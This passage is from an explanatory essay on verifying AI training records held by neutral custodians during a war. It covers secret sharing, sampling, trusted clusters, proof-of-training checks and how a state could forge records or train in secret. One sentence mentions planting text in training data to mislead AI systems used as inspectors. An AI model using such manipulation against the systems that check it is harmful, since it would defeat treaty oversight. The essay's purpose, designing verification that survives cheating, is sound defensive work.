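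The depositor could avoid relying on a cipher by splitting the records themselves into shares, as in POTSHARDS. Each share in that system carries only an approximate pointer to the next, so a thief following the pointers would have to request many wrong shares, which the archives might notice. Splitting hundreds of snapshots this way would take an impractical amount of storage, but 5 TB of sensitive training data would take only 35 TB across seven custodians.

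The parties could therefore choose a different number of copies for each kind of record. They could divide the most sensitive training data into shares, and keep two or three copies of the weights, encrypted with two ciphers. Logs of chip use reveal much less, so the parties could spread encrypted copies of them widely. Each party could even give a copy to its enemy, which has the strongest reason to make sure the evidence survives.

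## How can the records be checked without exposing them?

A depositor could fill 400 TB of drives with random bytes, and no custodian could tell them from well-encrypted model snapshots. Storage checks would pass throughout the war because they test only whether the bytes have changed. Like Blaze's forged access field, the deposit would pass every routine check without giving access to any real records. Inspectors would discover this only after the war, when the depositor could blame a corrupted key or a dishonest custodian. The parties therefore need to test deposits as they arrive.

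### Comparing the file with earlier commitments

A published hash of the ciphertext identifies the file the depositor handed over, but it doesn't show whether that file contains real records or noise. Comparing the unencrypted records with hashes that someone logged during training is more useful, because noise could not match those hashes.

Shavit proposes that the chips log these hashes. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes getting them from network taps, simple devices that hash the data passing through a data centre's cables. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. The developer would keep the data and produce any part the inspectors later asked for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors don't have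 to monitor every chip.

Cankaya considers it an advantage that confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted. In a war, that rule would repeat the problem at Karaj, because the only files would be in a building the enemy might bomb. Taps would suit custody only if the depositor also sent encrypted copies to the custodians.

### Proving that the shares fit the key

Feldman's method lets each custodian check its own share. In 1996 Markus Stadler proposed publicly verifiable secret sharing, in which anyone can check all the shares while they are encrypted. Berry Schoenmakers published a simpler version in 1999. With either scheme, a belligerent could confirm, without seeing the decrypted shares, that the neutral custodians had received working shares of its enemy's key.

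In the earlier example, custodian 1's share was 64, and anyone could compute its disguised form, 8^64 = 311 modulo 607, from the published numbers. If custodian 1's public key is 392, the depositor in Schoenmakers's scheme encrypts the share as 392^64 = 325 modulo 607. The depositor then has to prove that 311 and 325 were computed with the same exponent.

It picks a random number, say 10, and publishes 8^10 = 100 and 392^10 = 242. Only then does it receive a random challenge, say 3. It answers with 10 − 3·64, which is 20 modulo 101. Anyone can now check that

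$$8^{20} \cdot 311^{3} = 100 \quad\text{and}\quad 392^{20} \cdot 325^{3} = 242 \pmod{607}.$$

If the depositor had encrypted 65 instead of 64, the second result would have been 214. No one can learn anything about the share from the answer, 20, because the 10 was random. A cheat would have a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the challenge here, but almost none with realistically large numbers.

The proof establishes that any three custodians will rebuild the same key, which is fixed by the depositor's published numbers. A related technique, verifiable encryption, can show that an encrypted file key matches an earlier commitment. But a depositor could encrypt the file key correctly and still store noise in place of the records. To rule this out by proof alone, the depositor would have to prove every step of the decryption, which would be far too slow for 400 TB.

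As with Feldman's method, someone might eventually recover the key from the published values, so the parties should show them to as few people as possible.

### Opening a random sample

The parties can test the files themselves by opening a few. Once the depositor has committed to a large batch of records, the belligerents can draw the sample jointly, as in the storage checks. If 1 per cent of the records are false, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

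$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

The custodians don't have to use their key shares for this. In the earlier example of threshold decryption, the depositor locked the file key 100 with the random number 5, and stored 597 and 308 beside the record. On the day of the deposit, the depositor still knows the 100 and the 5, so it can take them and the record to a secure computer. The computer encrypts everything again and checks that the results match what the custodians hold. A match shows that the custodians could open that record. The depositor would have to keep its file keys until after the draw and then erase them.

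Sampling would expose an archive full of noise, but a careful cheat may need only one false record. In an archive of a million records, a sample of 300 would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including that record, and inspectors would have to open 950,000 records to have a 95 per cent chance. No sample would find a forbidden run that the depositor had left out of the archive.

Compute accounting might still reveal the omission. Three years of weekly chip logs come to only 156 files, so inspectors could check all of them and use sampling just for the snapshots and training data.

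### The trusted cluster

Someone has to examine the sampled records, but the depositor won't let its enemy read them. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The inspecting side supplies the hashes it has collected, and the depositor supplies the files. The cluster hashes the files and compares the results with the commitments. It then reruns part of the training, tests whether the model meets the agreed limits, and reports only whether the depositor passed or failed.

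Baker and colleagues would have the inspecting side provide and operate the computers, because it needs to trust the result, while the depositor controls the room around them to stop leaks. The depositor's guards can block radio signals, watch the operators and search them for storage devices on the way out. The two sides can also limit the size of the report, since a single yes or no reveals almost nothing but a few kilobytes could contain a valuable algorithm.

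Cankaya doubts that rival states can ever trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by altering its chemical composition without changing its layout, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own computers, that both sets receive the same files, and that a verdict be released only if both sets agree. Both sides would need to inspect only simple parts, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light so that each side can see what the other receives.

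A dishonest inspector could still leak one bit per check by choosing whether to cause a disagreement. Leaking a 256-bit key this way would take 256 checks, about half of which would end in a suspicious failure. The parties could therefore agree to investigate after a set number of failures.

Software can replace some human inspectors. Inspectors would remember what they had seen, but both sides can check that a program keeps only what it needs. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic that used code both sides could inspect. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI systems could read the sensitive data and output only a harmless conclusion, though they acknowledge that the systems would need to resist manipulation better. For example, a depositor might plant text in its own training data to mislead such a system.

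Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the room unnecessary. They let a depositor prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. It also describes a proof that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. This second proof takes less computation, and the amount doesn't grow with the length of the training. It could support a rule about what a model can do, but it wouldn't reveal how the developer trained it.

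Speed is the main obstacle to checking the records with zero-knowledge proofs. One system takes up to a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one update of a trillion-parameter model would take up to 28 hours, and training involves many thousands of updates. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but their approach depends on dedicated hardware. For now, checking the records in a guarded room looks more practical.

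### Building and guarding a cluster in wartime

Neither belligerent would send its model weights to a cluster on enemy soil, so the cluster would have to be in a neutral country. The parties should build it before the war, while their engineers can still inspect each other's equipment. Each belligerent would deposit its own records and inspect its enemy's, so they would need either two rooms or a way to swap roles. The host country's police could guard the building, while each belligerent's staff guarded the computers from the other side.

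The cluster would also have to be large enough. Suppose a run used 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days, and the depositor saved 200 snapshots. Rerunning one of the 199 segments between them would take about 5,000 chip-days. A cluster of 100 similar chips would need 50 days for each segment, and one with 1,000 chips would need five. Saving ten times as many snapshots would cut each segment to a tenth of its length, but the snapshots would take up 4,000 TB. The parties would have to agree on the number of snapshots before training begins, because nobody can add more afterwards.

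After the inspectors leave, custodians could still compare files with commitments and verify encrypted key shares, and the depositor's couriers could still bring samples to the neutral cluster. But the inspectors could no longer confirm that the hashes came from equipment that had not been tampered with. Cankaya's taps need physical guards, and Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features.

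He expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that a later inspection would find. The treaty could therefore require each belligerent to keep a random selection of its chips for inspection after the war. This would recover some of the lost evidence if enough chips survived and the owner didn't hide the damaged ones by claiming that bombs had destroyed them.

### Rerunning the training after the war

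After a full opening, inspectors can choose any segment and rerun it in the cluster. To judge the result, they can measure how far the rerun's final weights are from the recorded snapshot and divide that error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, a measure used in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the rerun ended 0.1 away from the snapshot, the error would be 1 per cent.

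Researchers have found several ways to fake a training history. A cheat can join records from different runs, start from conveniently chosen weights, or design the data to produce a result it already has. It might also submit code that only appears to train the model. Joins are especially hard to find by rerunning random segments. If one of the 199 segments is false, a check of ten has only a 5 per cent chance of including it.

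Choi and colleagues therefore look for cheap tests that inspectors can apply to every segment. One uses the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. For a piece of data d and a snapshot W, they define

$$M(d, W) = \text{average error on unseen data} - \text{error on } d.$$

If the average error is 3.0 and the error on d is 2.8, M is 0.2. In a genuine history, M should jump at the first snapshot after the model trained on d and then slowly fall. In experiments with small language models, M usually peaked at that snapshot. If a developer had skipped much of the declared data, M would not jump for the skipped items.

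They also require the starting weights and the order of the data to come from a random seed that the developer fixed in advance, which makes it much harder to construct a second training history that leads to the same model. Their checks can take as little as 1.3 per cent of the computing used in the original run. But they offer no proof that a new kind of forgery would fail, and they expect the checks to miss changes that affect only a few pieces of data.

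The order of training data also can't be set in advance when a model generates that data as it learns, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, where it improves by trial and error. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, but there is no proven method for this either.

The delay gives inspectors one advantage, because the depositor has to commit to its records during the war without knowing which tests will exist when the records are opened. Inspectors can keep some tests secret, as Shavit points out, and use new ones invented in the meantime. Forged records would therefore have to pass tests that did not exist when the forger made them.

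Delay can also hurt an honest depositor, because after a ten-year war its chips may be obsolete and its training code hard to run. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software takes around 10,000 times as much computing as using the chip itself. Custodians should therefore store some working chips and the original software with the records. Otherwise an honest record might fail a check for technical reasons, and the accuser could present the failure as proof of cheating.

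### Checking a run while it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) moves much of the checking to the time of training. Liu and Sharma designed the method to make research results easier to trust, but it also suits records that might not survive a war. A program on the developer's computers keeps a signed log of every update, including a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. A random draw then determines whether the update is repeated and the results compared. Because the draw comes after the update is logged, the developer can't cheat only on the updates that will escape a check.

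In Liu and Sharma's main tests, the program repeated 1 per cent of updates. Repetition alone would catch a single false update 1 per cent of the time, and at least one of 300 false updates 95 per cent of the time. The fingerprints add protection because a change that leaves them intact has to alter many weights at once. Liu and Sharma tried to change a model's behaviour while preserving its fingerprint, and the check detected every altered model they reported.

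In tests on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters, the system detected added, removed and substituted training data with near certainty, at levels that earlier research had found were enough to corrupt a model. The check by Choi and colleagues did not reliably catch added data. This matters for a treaty because a developer hiding forbidden training has good reason to leave data out of its declaration.

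Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took up to 19 per cent longer and used up to 11 per cent more memory. At that rate, a 100-day run would take up to 19 extra days. Shavit thought that developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent, so a government at war might well object to a delay of this size.

The program can send its log abroad as training proceeds. If a missile later destroyed the snapshots, a custodian would still have evidence that the declared updates took place. But without the snapshots, inspectors could no longer test what the model was able to do.

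The system's main weakness is that it assumes the developer can't forge or alter the program that signs the log. That may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but a state would have years to attack the program on its own computers. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would remove the need for this assumption, but would be slower. The largest model in the tests was about 500 times smaller than the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, and ran on only two processors. The method looks promising for custody, but somebody would first have to test it on a much larger run against a well-funded attacker.

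### Activity that nobody declares

These checks cover only the runs that the depositor has declared. A belligerent could hand over a complete and truthful archive of its permitted work while training a forbidden model in a secret data centre.

At a known site, inspectors can use compute accounting. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes another check, based on a property found in the everyday use of finished models but not in the training of advanced ones. If a data centre's work has this property, inspectors could conclude, without seeing the work itself, that the data centre isn't training an advanced model. This check also requires inspectors to know that the data centre exists.

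A secret site could be fairly small. Shavit calculates that 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a run of about 10^25 operations in a year. A belligerent that falsely reported 1,000 of these chips destroyed in an air strike, and moved them to a tunnel, could finish the run in about 115 days. He assumes that the chips work at full speed, so a real run might take two or three times as long, which is still well within the length of a long war.

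Shavit proposes finding missing chips by tracking each one from the factory to its owner. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips, so peacetime inspectors might be able to count them. In a war, a belligerent with its own factory could shut inspectors out and make unregistered chips. The parties could record every chip before the war and search for the missing ones afterwards, but a chip that had trained a secret model might have been scrapped by then.

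People may be a better source of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues argue that somebody in a group that large might talk to inspectors or be unable to lie convincingly in an interview. They also warn that a state could restrict a secret project to a few closely watched people, and that AI systems may take over more of the work. A sealed archive could support a witness's account of a declared run but would contain no record of a secret one.
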